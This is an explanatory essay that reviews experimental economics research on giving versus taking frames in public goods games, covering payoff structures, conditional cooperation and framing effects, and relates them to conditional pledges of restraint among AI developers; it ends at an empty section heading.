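# Giving versus taking frames in public goods and commons experiments, and which of them fits AI restraint

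## Two descriptions of the same dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of the psychological research, defines the term in roughly this way. One of its examples comes from Eugene, Oregon, where the authorities asked residents to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. Each resident gained by driving, since one car adds almost nothing to the smog, but they all had to breathe the smog that resulted if everyone drove.

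When self-interest conflicts with the collective interest, people can cooperate by contributing to something that does not yet exist, such as public transport or a blood bank, or by holding back from using something that already exists, such as drinking water or a rainforest. Economists and psychologists study both kinds of cooperation in the laboratory with small sums of real money. In *Applying a logic of appropriateness to understand behavioral differences*, Molenmaker, Lelieveld and colleagues (2022) treat the two as distinct types of dilemma with the same underlying conflict, and add that people may behave differently in them even when the structure is identical.

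AI restraint is a decision by a developer or state to forgo a gain in AI capability. Is this more like contributing to a shared pool or like not taking from an existing one, and what does the answer imply for pledges that depend on what rivals do?

### One game, two formulas

*Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017) uses a pair of games that shows the equivalence well. In both, four anonymous players form a group. Each token that ends up in a player's private account pays that player 1 point, worth 20 pence. Each token that ends up in the common pool pays 0.4 points to every member, including anyone who left nothing there. Economists call that 0.4 the marginal per capita return.

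In the Give frame the pool starts empty and each player holds 20 tokens. A player chooses a contribution c, anywhere from 0 to 20, and earns

20 − c + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

In the Take frame the pool starts with 80 tokens and the players hold none. A player chooses a withdrawal w, again from 0 to 20, and earns

w + 0.4 × (80 − sum of all four withdrawals).

Gächter and colleagues call the first game Provision and the second Maintenance. They are the same game, because substituting c = 20 − w for every player turns the first formula into the second. The private part, 20 − c, becomes w, and the four contributions add up to 80 minus the sum of the withdrawals. Contributing 8 tokens is therefore the same move as withdrawing 12, and both leave an effective contribution of 8 in the pool.

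If all four players cooperate fully, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 points. If nobody cooperates, the pool is empty and each player earns 20. If one player defects while the other three cooperate fully, the pool holds 60 tokens and everyone earns 24 points from it, but the defector also has 20 private tokens and so earns 44 in total. Compared with full cooperation, the defector gains 12 points, the other three lose 8 each, and the group's total falls from 128 points to 116.

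The same arithmetic gives the payoffs for any number of cooperating partners:

| Other players who leave all 20 tokens in the pool | Your payoff if you leave 20 | Your payoff if you keep or take 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

The right-hand column is 12 points higher than the middle one in every row. A player earns 1 point from each token kept privately but only 0.4 from each token in the pool, so cooperating loses the player 0.6 points per token, or 12 points for all 20, whatever the others do. A player who cares only about money will therefore contribute nothing in the Give frame and withdraw everything in the Take frame. Game theorists call such a choice a dominating strategy. Dawes calls the outcome a deficient equilibrium because no player can gain by switching alone, yet all four would prefer the outcome in which everyone cooperated.

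The dilemma exists only when the marginal per capita return is between a quarter and 1. Above 1, even a selfish player would gain by contributing. Below a quarter, a token in the pool would earn the four players less in total than it earns in one private account, so they would have no reason to want it there. At 0.4, a token in the pool earns the group 1.6 points, of which 0.4 goes to the player who left it there.

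These are linear public goods games, in which each token in the pool yields the same return no matter how many are already there. Threshold games differ because the benefit arrives only once contributions reach a set level, and common-pool resources differ because one user's extraction leaves less for the rest.

Each participant saw only one frame, so they did not have to notice that the two were equivalent. They did have to pass a comprehension test, with matching questions in each frame. In one Give question, the other three players contribute 30 tokens between them, and the participant has to work out their own earnings from contributing 8. In the Take version, the other three withdraw 30 of the 60 tokens open to them, and the participant withdraws 12. The answer to both is 27.2 points. Any differences in behaviour between the frames therefore did not come from differences in payoffs.

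### Where the names come from

Dawes supplied the labels "give some" and "take some" in his 1980 review, but he applied them to two different games rather than to two descriptions of the same dilemma. In the "Take Some" game, three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3 but costs all three players, including the holder, $1 each. Each player therefore gets $1 if all choose blue and nothing if all choose red. In the "Give Some" game, which Dawes took from research by Bonacich, each of five players either keeps $8 or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Each player gets $12 if all give and $8 if all keep.

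Defecting pays $1 more than cooperating in the first game and $8 more in the second, so a difference in cooperation between them could not be attributed to giving versus taking. The "Take Some" game also has no pool to take from, despite its name. A player who holds up a red chip simply causes the others a loss. Later experimenters kept the names, equalised the payoffs and added a shared pool of tokens.

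The idea that differently described dilemmas can be formally the same is older than the labels. Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-Making*, used an earlier version of the poker-chip game and the overgrazed pasture that Garrett Hardin made famous. Ten people each graze one bull of 1,000 pounds. If one of them adds a second bull, every animal's weight falls to 900 pounds. That person then has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the total weight of the herd falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

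Building on work by Hamburger, Dawes proved that a simple algebraic version of this commons problem is identical to each player playing a two-person prisoner's dilemma against every other player at once. The proof applies to the four-player token game if players choose all or nothing. Each player then plays three prisoner's dilemmas and gets a flat 8 points on top. In each dilemma, two cooperators get 8 points each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 12 while the cooperator gets 0. A lone defector therefore gets three lots of 12 plus the flat 8, or 44 points.

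### Who matches whom, and how to find out

The players so far have been selfish, but real players often are not, and many will cooperate if they think the others are cooperating. That willingness can change a player's return from cooperating. A player who leaves one more token in the pool loses 0.6 points if nobody responds. If each of the other three does the same, the pool grows by four tokens and the first player receives 1.6 points for a token that was worth 1 in private. The first player breaks even if the other three leave a total of one and a half more tokens. A pledge of the form "I will if you will" relies on this kind of matching.

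Watching people play is a poor way to measure how willing they are to match others' cooperation. As Gächter and colleagues point out, someone who would gladly match the others but expects them to leave nothing will leave nothing, just like someone who never cooperates. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to ask what each would do in cases that may never arise, and has to make the answers affect what they earn.

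Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) did this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* with a variant of the strategy method, which Selten had devised in 1967 for an experiment on oligopoly. They used only the Give frame, with the payoff formula above. Each player made two decisions without knowing anyone else's. The first was an ordinary contribution between 0 and 20. For the second, the player filled in a 21-row table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three (rounded to a whole number).

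A random draw then picked one player in each group, whose contribution was taken from her table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player has written "5" in the row for 6. She contributes 5, the pool holds 23 tokens, and she earns 15 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2 points. Nobody knows beforehand whom the draw will pick or which row will apply, so any entry could affect a player's earnings. A selfish player should write zero in all 21 rows. Because the game is played only once, a player whose entries rise with the others' average cannot be building a reputation.

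Gächter and colleagues used the same procedure in the Take frame, asking each player how much they would withdraw for every possible average withdrawal by the others. In the example just given, the three players would have withdrawn 16, 14 and 12 tokens, and the fourth would have written "15" in the row for 14. The instructions list the cases from zero upwards in both frames, so the Give table starts with the others' least cooperative behaviour and the Take table with their most cooperative. Researchers convert withdrawals into effective contributions before they compare the two frames.

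Gächter and colleagues use the completed tables to sort people into types. A conditional cooperator is a player whose effective contribution rises with that of the others. To qualify, a player's effective contribution must either never fall as the others' rises, or have a positive rank correlation with theirs that is significant at the 1% level. A free rider contributes nothing, or withdraws everything, in every row. Everyone else goes into a residual class.

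The residual class is a mixed bag, and a second sorting shows what is in it. Gächter and colleagues let a clustering algorithm group the tables from both frames by similarity, with no types laid down in advance, and it produced six groups. These are their average effective contributions:

| Group | When the others leave 0 tokens | When the others leave 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong conditional cooperators | 0.3 | 18.3 |
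| Weak conditional cooperators | 0.1 | 12.7 |
| Selfish | 0.25 at most | 0.25 at most |
| Altruists | 18.7 at least | 18.7 at least |
| Midrange | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Triangle contributors | 1.2 | 2.6, after a peak of 7.6 when the others leave 10 |

Even the strong conditional cooperators contribute slightly less than a full match. Fischbacher and colleagues found the same in 2001 among 44 Zurich students, of whom 22 were conditional cooperators, 13 were free riders, 6 gave contributions that rose and then fell, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and only 11.9% of the entries in that group's tables were above an exact match. The label "conditional cooperator" overstates how cooperative some of them were, since they gave more when others did but still gave less than the others.

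### Three things a frame can change

The words "give" and "take" hide more than one difference. Cartwright (2016), in *Supplementary information to 'A Comment on Framing Effects in Linear Public Good Games'*, sorts the instructions from past experiments along three dimensions. The externality dimension concerns whether the text stresses the good that cooperation does to the others or the harm that its absence does them. The choice dimension concerns the act itself, contributing or withdrawing. The third is the initial allocation, meaning where the tokens sit before anyone decides. For the four-player game, sample instructions might read:

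| Dimension | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | "Each token in the pool earns every other member 0.4 points." | "Each token outside the pool costs every other member 0.4 points." |
| Choice | "Decide how many tokens to contribute." | "Decide how many tokens to withdraw." |
| Initial allocation | "You have 20 tokens and the pool is empty." | "You have no tokens and the pool holds 80." |

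The Give and Take frames defined above differ in both the act and the starting place, which nearly always change together. They can be varied separately, and Molenmaker and colleagues designed their second experiment to test whether the starting place matters whichever act the players perform.

An experimenter can change the externality frame without changing the other two. Andreoni (1994) did so in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* while keeping the incentives identical. In the four-player game, the experimenter could tell players that they earn 1 point for each token they keep and 0.4 for each token of their own in the pool, that they lose 0.4 for each token another player keeps, and that everyone receives 24 points automatically. Full cooperation still pays 8 + 24 = 32, universal defection still pays 20 + 24 − 24 = 20, and a lone defector still gets 44, but the others' selfishness now appears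 as a deduction.

Because the dimensions are separate, Cartwright and Ramalingam, in *Framing effects in public good games*, could write instructions for all four combinations of Give or Take with positive or negative wording. Their game had a return of 0.5 instead of 0.4. Players in the positive Take version read that each token they did not withdraw would raise the earnings of the other three players, while those in the negative Give version read that each token they did not contribute would lower those earnings.

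Most experimenters have been less careful, and it can be hard to tell what a given study varied. Cartwright admits that sorting the studies requires subjective judgement. He places an early version of the Gächter, Kölle and Quercia design among those that differ on all three dimensions, because its Take instructions dwell more on moving tokens into the private account, though he describes the contrast as subtler than in some other work. He quotes Cox and Stoddard's Take instructions, which state that each token a player moves out reduces what every member gets by three quarters of a token. Gächter and colleagues' instructions contain nothing so pointed. In both frames, participants read that every member profits equally from whatever anyone puts into the project or, in the Take version, leaves in it, which is positive wording. On Cartwright's reading, some of the gap between their two frames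 could still come from the externality wording, but the instructions contain little of it.

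## Experiments on how much people contribute

People who play a linear public goods game for ten rounds usually put about half of their tokens in the pool in the first round and between 20% and 40% by the tenth. They tend to behave much more selfishly in experiments where selfish choices plainly hurt the other players. Plott, for example, ran a market in which every deal did "damage" to all the traders, and they mostly ignored it. Andreoni pointed out this contrast and suspected that the description of the game might explain part of it, since public goods players read about the good they can do and Plott's traders read about harm.

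### Wording that stresses harm

Andreoni put his players in groups of five and gave each of them 60 tokens to divide between a private account and the pool. A token in the private account earned its owner 1 cent, and a token in the pool earned half a cent for each of the five. A player who keeps x tokens and puts g in the pool therefore earns

x + ½g + ½ × (sum of the other four players' g).

The positive instructions describe this formula directly. For the negative instructions, Andreoni rewrote it in terms of what the others keep. Each of the other four puts in 60 minus whatever they keep, so the last term equals ½ × (240 − the sum of what they keep), and the player earns

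x + ½g − ½ × (sum of the other four players' x) + 120.

Players in the negative frame read that each token they keep costs every other player half a cent, and that they will also receive 120 cents automatically in each round. This payment makes the payoffs the same in both frames. Without it, if everyone kept all their tokens, each player in the negative frame would earn 60 cents from their own tokens, lose 120 cents because of the tokens the others kept, and finish the round 60 cents down. In the positive frame, the same choices leave each player 60 cents up, a difference of 120 cents.

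Andreoni varied only the externality dimension. Players in both frames split tokens that began in neither account, so he did not compare giving with taking, although later researchers often cite him as if he had. He did point out that the negative wording hints that other people's tokens start in the pool, because it describes automatic earnings that those people can reduce.

He recruited 80 students from intermediate economics classes, 40 for each frame. They played ten rounds, and a computer drew new groups each round so that nobody could build a reputation. In repeated games like this one, "free riding" means leaving nothing in the pool in a given round, which is a looser test than leaving nothing regardless of what the others do.

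| | Wording stresses benefit | Wording stresses harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens put in the pool, round 1 | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| Share of tokens put in the pool, round 10 | 20.9% | 1.0% |
| Share of tokens put in the pool, all rounds | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Players free riding, round 1 | 30% | 47.5% |
| Players free riding, round 10 | 42.5% | 90% |
| Players free riding, all rounds | 34.5% | 63.5% |

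Students took home $8.24 on average, when they would have earned $6 if nobody had ever cooperated and $15 if everybody always had.

The result looks solid for an experiment of this size. Andreoni ran each frame twice, with a separate group of 20 people each time. Contributions averaged 38% and 29% in the two positive groups, and 16% and 17% in the two negative groups. The gap was also statistically significant in the first round alone, before participants had seen anyone else's choices. In later rounds they had influenced one another, so their choices no longer count as independent observations. Confusion is an unlikely cause, because only one of the 80 participants failed a quiz afterwards about which choices would earn them the most.

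The payoffs are identical in both frames, so people who cared only about how much everyone earns would have behaved the same way in each. Andreoni concluded that people must also care about the act itself, and that the pleasure of doing good, which he called "warm glow", is stronger than the discomfort of doing harm, which he called "cold prickle".

In a follow-up, Park (2000) repeated the comparison, again changing only the externality wording, and added a measure of how much each player valued other people's outcomes. Contributions were again lower overall when the text stressed harm. But the drop came mainly from players with an individualistic outlook, and Park found no significant difference among those with a cooperative one. The size of the effect in an experiment may therefore depend on its mix of players. Isaksen, Brekke and Richter (2019), in *Positive framing does not solve the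 tragedy of the commons*, also found the wording effect in a linear game, but not in two games with non-linear payoffs.

### Giving against taking

Khadjavi and Lange (2014), in *Doing good or doing harm*, ran the comparison that people often attribute to Andreoni. They recruited 160 students at the University of Hamburg, who stayed in the same groups of four for ten periods and learned the group's total after each period. The Give and Take frames had the same tokens and payoffs as the four-player game that Gächter, Kölle and Quercia used.

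The average effective contribution was 7.71 tokens out of 20 in the Give frame and 4.44 in the Take frame. This gap of 16 percentage points is very close to Andreoni's 17, but the evidence for it is weaker. There were nine Give groups and eleven Take groups, and whether the difference between their averages is significant depends on the test. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, gives a p-value of 0.056, while a rank-based test gives 0.27. Khadjavi and Lange make a decent case for Welch's test, because contributions varied much more between Give groups than between Take groups, but the result still deserves limited weight.

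They also ran two treatments in which the pool started partly full.

| Treatment | Pool at start | Each player's tokens at start | What a player could do | Average effective contribution | Choices at the selfish limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 0 | 20 | Add up to 20 | 7.71 | 34% |
| Take | 80 | 0 | Withdraw up to 20 | 4.44 | 53% |
| Give or take | 32 | 12 | Add up to 12 or withdraw up to 8 | 7.23 | 45% |
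| Give from a part-full pool | 32 | 12 | Add up to 12 | 12.84 | 25% |

Players who could both give and take left almost as much in the pool as players who could only give. If the chance to take made people selfish by itself, their average should have fallen between the Give and Take results. Khadjavi and Lange infer that part of the drop in the pure Take frame comes from having no option to give. Although the averages were similar, more choices were at the selfish limit than in the Give frame, and larger contributions by the remaining players offset them.

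The 12.84 in the last row partly reflects the rules, since nobody in that treatment could leave fewer than 8 tokens. The share of people who gave anything is more informative. In the first period, 87.5% added tokens to the partly filled pool when they could only add, but only 65% did so when they could also withdraw. Some people apparently give a little when giving nothing is the meanest option, but give nothing when a meaner option exists. Khadjavi and Lange suggest that people judge what they do against what they could have done, so someone who takes less than the maximum may already feel they are doing good.

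Hoyer and colleagues (2014), in *Destructive behavior in a Fragile Public Good game*, also let players contribute or take. A substantial number damaged the public good, which sometimes soured relationships for the rest of the game. Positive framing led to fewer destructive choices.

Khadjavi and Lange varied at least the act and the starting place. They describe their language as neutral because participants read only about "transfers" between a private and a group account. Cartwright nevertheless codes the Take text as negative, since most of it concerns transfers into the private account, so on his reading the two frames differ on all three dimensions. He codes the contributing and taking frames of Cox (2015), in *Decomposing the effects of negative framing in linear public goods games*, the same way. Cox compared contributing with taking and, separately, gains with losses. In the loss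 version the pool starts in deficit, a feature outside Cartwright's three dimensions. Cooperation fell under taking but not under losses, and framing affected men more than women.

Some experiments that compared giving with taking found no drop in contributions. In *New hope for the voluntary contributions mechanism*, Messer, Zarghamee and colleagues (2007) had business students play ten rounds with a low return from the pool. The tokens started either in private accounts or in the pool. By Cartwright's coding the wording was positive in both cases, so the act and the starting place changed but the externality frame did not. The abstract reports last-round contributions ranging from 18% to 94%, but that range does not measure the effect of the frame. The 94% came from groups whose tokens started in the pool and who could also talk beforehand and vote, while the 18% came from groups whose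 tokens started in private accounts and who could do neither. Cox and Stoddard's survey of earlier work lists the experiment among those with no framing effect.

In a follow-up, *Context Effects in a Negatively Framed Social Dilemma Experiment*, Messer, Suter and Yan (2013) kept the wording negative throughout and again varied talking, voting and where the tokens started. Talking and voting still made people more cooperative, but this time their effect was largest when the tokens started in private accounts. Messer, Suter and Yan conclude that once players can communicate, the effect of the starting place depends on whether the text stresses benefit or harm. If so, measuring the effect of each dimension separately and adding them up may give the wrong total.

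The survey also lists Sell and Son's 1997 comparison of giving with taking, in groups with fixed membership, as showing no framing effect. In 1986, Brewer and Kramer found that people cooperated more when they took from a shared resource than when they gave to one, the opposite of what Khadjavi and Lange later found. Both comparisons changed the act and the starting place.

### Fixed groups, changing groups and feedback

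Cox and Stoddard thought that the circumstances of play might explain why the results disagreed. A player who takes everything may feel more shame if others can see who did it, and that shame may matter more in a group that stays together. They had 252 students at the University of South Dakota play 15 rounds in groups of three, with 80 tokens each and a return of 0.75. In the Take frame, the pool opened with 540 tokens (the three players' 240 tokens multiplied by 2.25), and each token that a player withdrew shrank it by 2.25. The Take text states this loss, so the frames differ on all three dimensions. Half of the treatments kept the groups together and half reshuffled them every round. Within each half, some players learned only the group's total and others saw what each member had done.

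The researchers expected more cooperation in the Give frame, but in the first round the Take players cooperated more in all four comparisons, with p-values between 0.011 and 0.066. Over all 15 rounds, average cooperation did not reliably differ between the two frames.

The number of people at the extremes did change. In fixed groups that saw only group totals, the odds that a player left nothing were more than nine times as high in the Take frame as in the Give frame. Yet full cooperation was most common in fixed groups with the Take frame and individual feedback. Men went to both extremes more often than women. The evidence from the reshuffled groups is much weaker. Players in those groups kept meeting each other's partners, so their choices were not independent, and each treatment had only two separate pools.

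### Does the wording explain the disagreement?

Cox and Stoddard's survey covers 17 earlier experiments. Eight found more cooperation in the Give frame, seven found no difference and two found more in the Take frame. But three of the eight (Andreoni's, Park's and a further follow-up by Fujimoto and Park) did not compare giving with taking. Without those three, five experiments found more cooperation in the Give frame, seven found no difference and two found more in the Take frame.

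Cartwright argued in 2016 that the results are much less confusing when experiments are sorted by what their instructions stress. In all three experiments that changed only the externality wording, contributions were lower when the text stressed harm. Few of those that compared giving with taking but kept the wording positive found a strong effect on average contributions, and the difference went in each direction equally often. Most of those that switched from a positive Give text to a negative Take text did find a strong effect. He points out that Khadjavi and Lange's round-by-round averages closely resemble Andreoni's, as one would expect if the harm wording caused the effect in both. On this view, asking people to take instead of give has little effect on how much they leave in the pool on average, though Cartwright accepts that it can change their beliefs and the number of free riders.

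This explanation is neat, but it depends heavily on how Cartwright codes the instructions. He calls a text negative if it dwells on acts that hurt the other players, and withdrawing tokens counts as such an act. Take instructions have to mention withdrawals, so even a fairly plain Take text can easily be coded as negative. He calls a text positive only if it resembles the one by Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter, which tells players how much the group gains if they withdraw one token less. Cox and Stoddard's results are also a problem for his explanation, because their Take text is about as negative as these texts get, and average cooperation did not fall.

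Cartwright and Ramalingam varied the wording independently of the act and the starting place by trying their four sets of instructions on 188 participants at the University of Essex. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds, and each player could leave up to 20 tokens in the pool per round. Cartwright and Ramalingam expected the wording, but not the act, to affect the average contribution.

| Instructions | Groups | Average share of tokens in the pool | Players leaving nothing | Players leaving all 20 |
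|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give, stressing benefit | 11 | 39% | 28% | 15% |
| Give, stressing harm | 12 | 48% | 23% | 22% |
| Take, stressing benefit | 12 | 36% | 49% | 27% |
| Take, stressing harm | 12 | 35% | 48% | 19% |

A test across all four treatments found no significant difference in average contributions (p = 0.22). The wording effect that Cartwright had called robust did not appear. In the Give frame, players who read about harm even contributed a little more than those who read about benefit, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

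A rough calculation from the reported averages and standard deviations indicates how large an effect the null result from 47 groups can rule out. With the Give and Take treatments combined, harm wording raised contributions by about 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −7 to +15). Andreoni's drop of 17 points is well outside that range. With the two wordings combined, contributions were about 8 points higher in the Give frame than in the Take frame (interval about −2 to +19). That range includes both zero and the 16-point gap that Khadjavi and Lange found. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large wording effect in this setting, but much weaker evidence against a give-take effect on average contributions. This is close to the reverse of what Cartwright's explanation would predict.

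The setting may matter. Andreoni reshuffled his groups for ten rounds, whereas the Essex groups stayed together for 20. Cartwright and Ramalingam suggest that their long, detailed instructions helped people understand the game, which may have weakened the gut reaction behind warm glow and cold prickle. They do not think their wording was too subtle, because the instructions repeated it many times. They also mention an experiment by Böhm and Theelen in which the externality wording mattered only when the outcomes were losses. Isaksen, Brekke and Richter, however, did find the effect in a linear game, in work published the same year. Perhaps harm wording can reduce contributions considerably, under conditions that nobody has yet identified.

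### More people at the extremes

The Essex results are much clearer on free riding. In a typical round, about 25% of players left nothing in the Give frame, against about 48% in the Take frame, or roughly one player versus two in a group of four. The difference between frames was significant under both the benefit wording (p = 0.011) and the harm wording (p = 0.009). Within each frame, the wording made no detectable difference.

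The average fell by less than this might suggest because some players cooperated more in the Take frame. When the wording stressed benefit, the share who left all 20 tokens rose from 15% in the Give frame to 27% in the Take frame, and the share who left some but not all fell from 57% to 24%. When the wording stressed harm, full cooperation did not rise significantly to offset the free riders, and the gap between the Give and Take averages was widest, at 13 points, though still only marginally significant (p = 0.083).

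Cox and Stoddard had seen a similar spread towards the extremes in South Dakota, and free riding was also more common under taking in Hamburg. This is probably the most consistent finding in the give-take experiments, and averages don't show it. When many players leave either everything or nothing, a few more of either kind can move a small sample's average a long way, which may be why small experiments disagree so often. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia make a related argument from simulations in which a real difference between the frames often fails to show up.

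A conditional pledge is sensitive to this spread. If four developers each leave half of what they could take, each sees three others showing some restraint. If two take nothing and two take all they can, the average is the same, but the two who held back see two rivals who showed no restraint.

### Larger samples

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent experiment to include both frames, reported in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran games under 360 sets of rules, with 2 to 20 players and 1 to 30 rounds. They varied 14 features, including whether each player's 20 coins started in a private account, from which players contributed, or in the pool, from which they withdrew. Their main question was whether a group earns more when its members can pay to fine each other, so they analyzed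 how the frame alters the effect of fines and did not compare average contributions in the two frames.

The frame mattered a good deal for that question. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how much groups would earn with fines available, then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling the frame raised the error by 18%, more than scrambling any other feature except whether players could chat, which raised it by 60%. Starting the coins in the pool made fines more beneficial when players could leave any amount, but less beneficial when they had to leave all or nothing. Most experimenters use only one version of that rule, so two competent experiments on the same frames could reach opposite conclusions. The analysis of individual features was exploratory, though, and this reversal needs a direct test.

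The closest thing to a meta-analysis covers the dictator game, a simpler game in which one player decides how to divide some money with a recipient who has no say. In *Taking games*, Flage (2025) pooled 39 experiments with a version in which the dictator takes money from the recipient instead of giving it. Across 7,262 decisions, dictators were more generous when they took than when they gave, which is evidence against the idea that taking simply brings out people's selfishness. But the result may not carry over to public goods games, where players, unlike dictators, can match each other's cooperation or resent each other's free riding.

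## Experiments on matching and punishing others

Gächter and colleagues measured how 876 students at the University of Nottingham responded to one another's cooperation in the Give and Take frames. The frames differed in both the act and where the resources started, while the wording stayed mostly positive.

Every student first filled in the 21-row table for one frame and saw no results from it until the session ended. The students then played the same game in one of four settings.

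| Setting | Students | What they played |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 288 | A single decision |
| Changing groups | 256 | 27 rounds, with new groups of four each round |
| Fixed groups | 160 | 27 rounds in the same group |
| Fixed groups with punishment | 172 | 27 rounds in the same group, with a chance to fine the others |

Players in the repeated settings did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to stop cooperating in the last one. The students also guessed how much the other three would leave on average, and a close guess earned them up to 3 extra points. Gächter and colleagues therefore knew how each student would respond to others, what they expected from others, and what they did.

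### Fewer people match when taking

In the three settings without punishment, 704 students filled in the table.

| Type | Give frame | Take frame |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 64% | 42% |
| Free riders | 17% | 28% |
| Everyone else | 19% | 30% |

All three gaps are far too large to be due to chance. They also compound in a small group. If types mix at random, all four members are conditional cooperators about 17% of the time in the Give frame and 3% in the Take frame. The chance of at least one free rider rises from 53% in the Give frame to 73% in the Take frame.

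The sorting by clustering algorithm, which Gächter and colleagues used as a check, gives a better idea of who is missing.

| Group | Give frame | Take frame |
|---|---|---|
| Strong conditional cooperators | 39% | 32% |
| Weak conditional cooperators | 20% | 7% |
| Selfish | 22% | 30% |
| Midrange | 7% | 13% |
| Altruists | 2% | 5% |
| Triangle contributors | 11% | 12% |

Most of the drop is among weak conditional cooperators, who respond to full cooperation by others with about 13 of their 20 tokens. Strong conditional cooperators are only 7 percentage points less common in the Take frame, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). Weak cooperators therefore seem the most likely to stop cooperating when the choice is framed as taking, though nobody knows which individuals would have changed type in the other frame.

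The Take frame also had more midrange players and altruists, who leave a lot in the pool even when the others leave nothing. They complicate the picture. Gächter and colleagues fitted a straight line to everyone's answers in each frame. If the other three leave an average of x tokens, the typical student leaves about

1.26 + 0.51x in the Give frame, and

3.06 + 0.33x in the Take frame.

The lines cross where the others leave about 10 tokens. When the others leave everything, students leave 11.4 tokens in the Give frame and 9.7 in the Take frame. When the others leave nothing, students leave 1.3 tokens in the Give frame and 3.1 in the Take frame. So the Take frame weakens the link between one person's cooperation and everyone else's, but it does not lower cooperation at every level.

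The method of asking may affect how much people match. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* (Columbus and Böhm, 2021) compared conditional answers with ordinary simultaneous choices in a prisoner's dilemma, without varying the frame. When players had to give a response to each possible move, the norm they had in mind shifted from "give half" to "match the others". Conditional cooperators who expected little from the others then cooperated less than they did in ordinary play. The measured shares of each type may therefore be somewhat inaccurate in both frames, but the gap between the frames should remain if the method affects both in the same way.

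### What happened to the pool

The pool never came close to the 80 tokens that full cooperation would bring.

| Setting | Average pool, Give frame | Average pool, Take frame | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 32.6 | 23.8 | 0.014 |
| Changing groups, first round | 29.5 | 22.7 | 0.059 |
| Changing groups, all rounds | 8.2 | 7.0 | 0.50 |
| Fixed groups, first round | 41.3 | 27.7 | 0.005 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 16.9 | 10.6 | 0.035 |

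In the one-shot game, 23% of the Take groups and none of the Give groups ended with fewer than 8 tokens in the pool. Cooperation then collapsed in both frames when groups kept changing. In the last nine rounds, the pool averaged 3.8 tokens in the Give frame and 4.9 in the Take frame, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In fixed groups, more of the initial gap between frames persisted. The Give pool held 23.7 tokens in the first nine rounds, against 14.8 in the Take pool. It stayed 4 to 6 tokens larger after that, but the gap was not significant in either of the later nine-round blocks on its own. The evidence for an early difference is good, but with only 20 groups in each frame, the evidence that it lasted is only suggestive.

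Players who stay together have a selfish reason to cooperate, because cooperating now may keep the others cooperating later. In the Give frame, fixed groups contributed twice as much on average as changing groups. In the Take frame, the increase was only 3.6 tokens, which could easily be chance. Gächter and colleagues conclude that repeated contact helps much less when people take, but they rely on one increase being significant and the other not, which is weak evidence that the increases differ. The difference between the increases is about 5 tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +15 based on the reported standard errors.

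### Matching from one round to the next

Gächter and colleagues also measured how closely each player's choice followed what the other three had left in the previous round. The figures below are the number of extra tokens a player left for each extra token the others had left, on average, in that previous round.

| | Give frame | Take frame |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, everyone | 0.43 | 0.17 |
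| Changing groups, conditional cooperators only | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Fixed groups, everyone | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Fixed groups, conditional cooperators only | 0.72 | 0.62 |

In changing groups, the Take frame had fewer conditional cooperators, and they matched others about half as strongly as conditional cooperators in the Give frame did. In fixed groups, the gap in matching among conditional cooperators was small and only marginally significant. Gächter and colleagues also related each choice to what the player expected from the others in the same round. Matching was again weaker in the Take frame, but the difference was significant only in changing groups.

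These numbers allow a rough test of whether a generous first move pays for itself. As before, that requires the other three players to respond to an extra token with a total of 1.5 more. Suppose a player in a fixed group leaves one extra token once and then goes back to her usual level. At the matching rates in the table, the other three together leave 0.64 extra tokens in the next round in the Give frame and 0.42 in the Take frame. They then respond to one another, with a smaller effect each round. Over all the rounds after her extra token, their response totals about 1.1 tokens in the Give frame and 0.6 in the Take frame.

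A player who moves first ends up losing about 0.16 points in the giving frame and 0.37 in the taking frame. These figures probably understate the loss, because the calculation treats a statistical association as causal, and players in the same group share a history that pushes their choices in the same direction.

### Attitudes, expectations and choices

A student's completed table and her guess about the others together predict her own choice. If she expects the others to leave 8 tokens and wrote "6" in the row for 8, she should leave 6. In the one-shot game, the prediction was within 2 tokens of the actual choice for 62% of students in the Give frame and 63% in the Take frame. It was about equally accurate in the first round of the repeated games. So people in the Take frame are no more erratic than people in the Give frame, but they differ in how they respond to others and in what they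 expect from them.

Expectations differed a good deal between the frames. Students in the one-shot game expected the others to leave 9.6 tokens on average in the Give frame and 7.8 in the Take frame. Both groups were too optimistic, since the actual averages were 8.2 and 6.0, but cooperation was higher in the Give frame, as their expectations implied.

Gächter and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation under taking mainly to weaker matching, but the fitted lines suggest that lower expectations in the Take frame explain much of the first-round gap. On those lines, a student who expects the others to leave 9 tokens leaves about 5.8 in the Give frame and 6.1 in the Take frame, so the average response is almost the same in both frames at the level of cooperation people actually expected. A straight line is a crude summary of such varied answers, so this is only a rough reading. Weaker matching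 could also explain the lower expectations, if students guessed that others would be less willing to match them.

### How quickly cooperation could unravel

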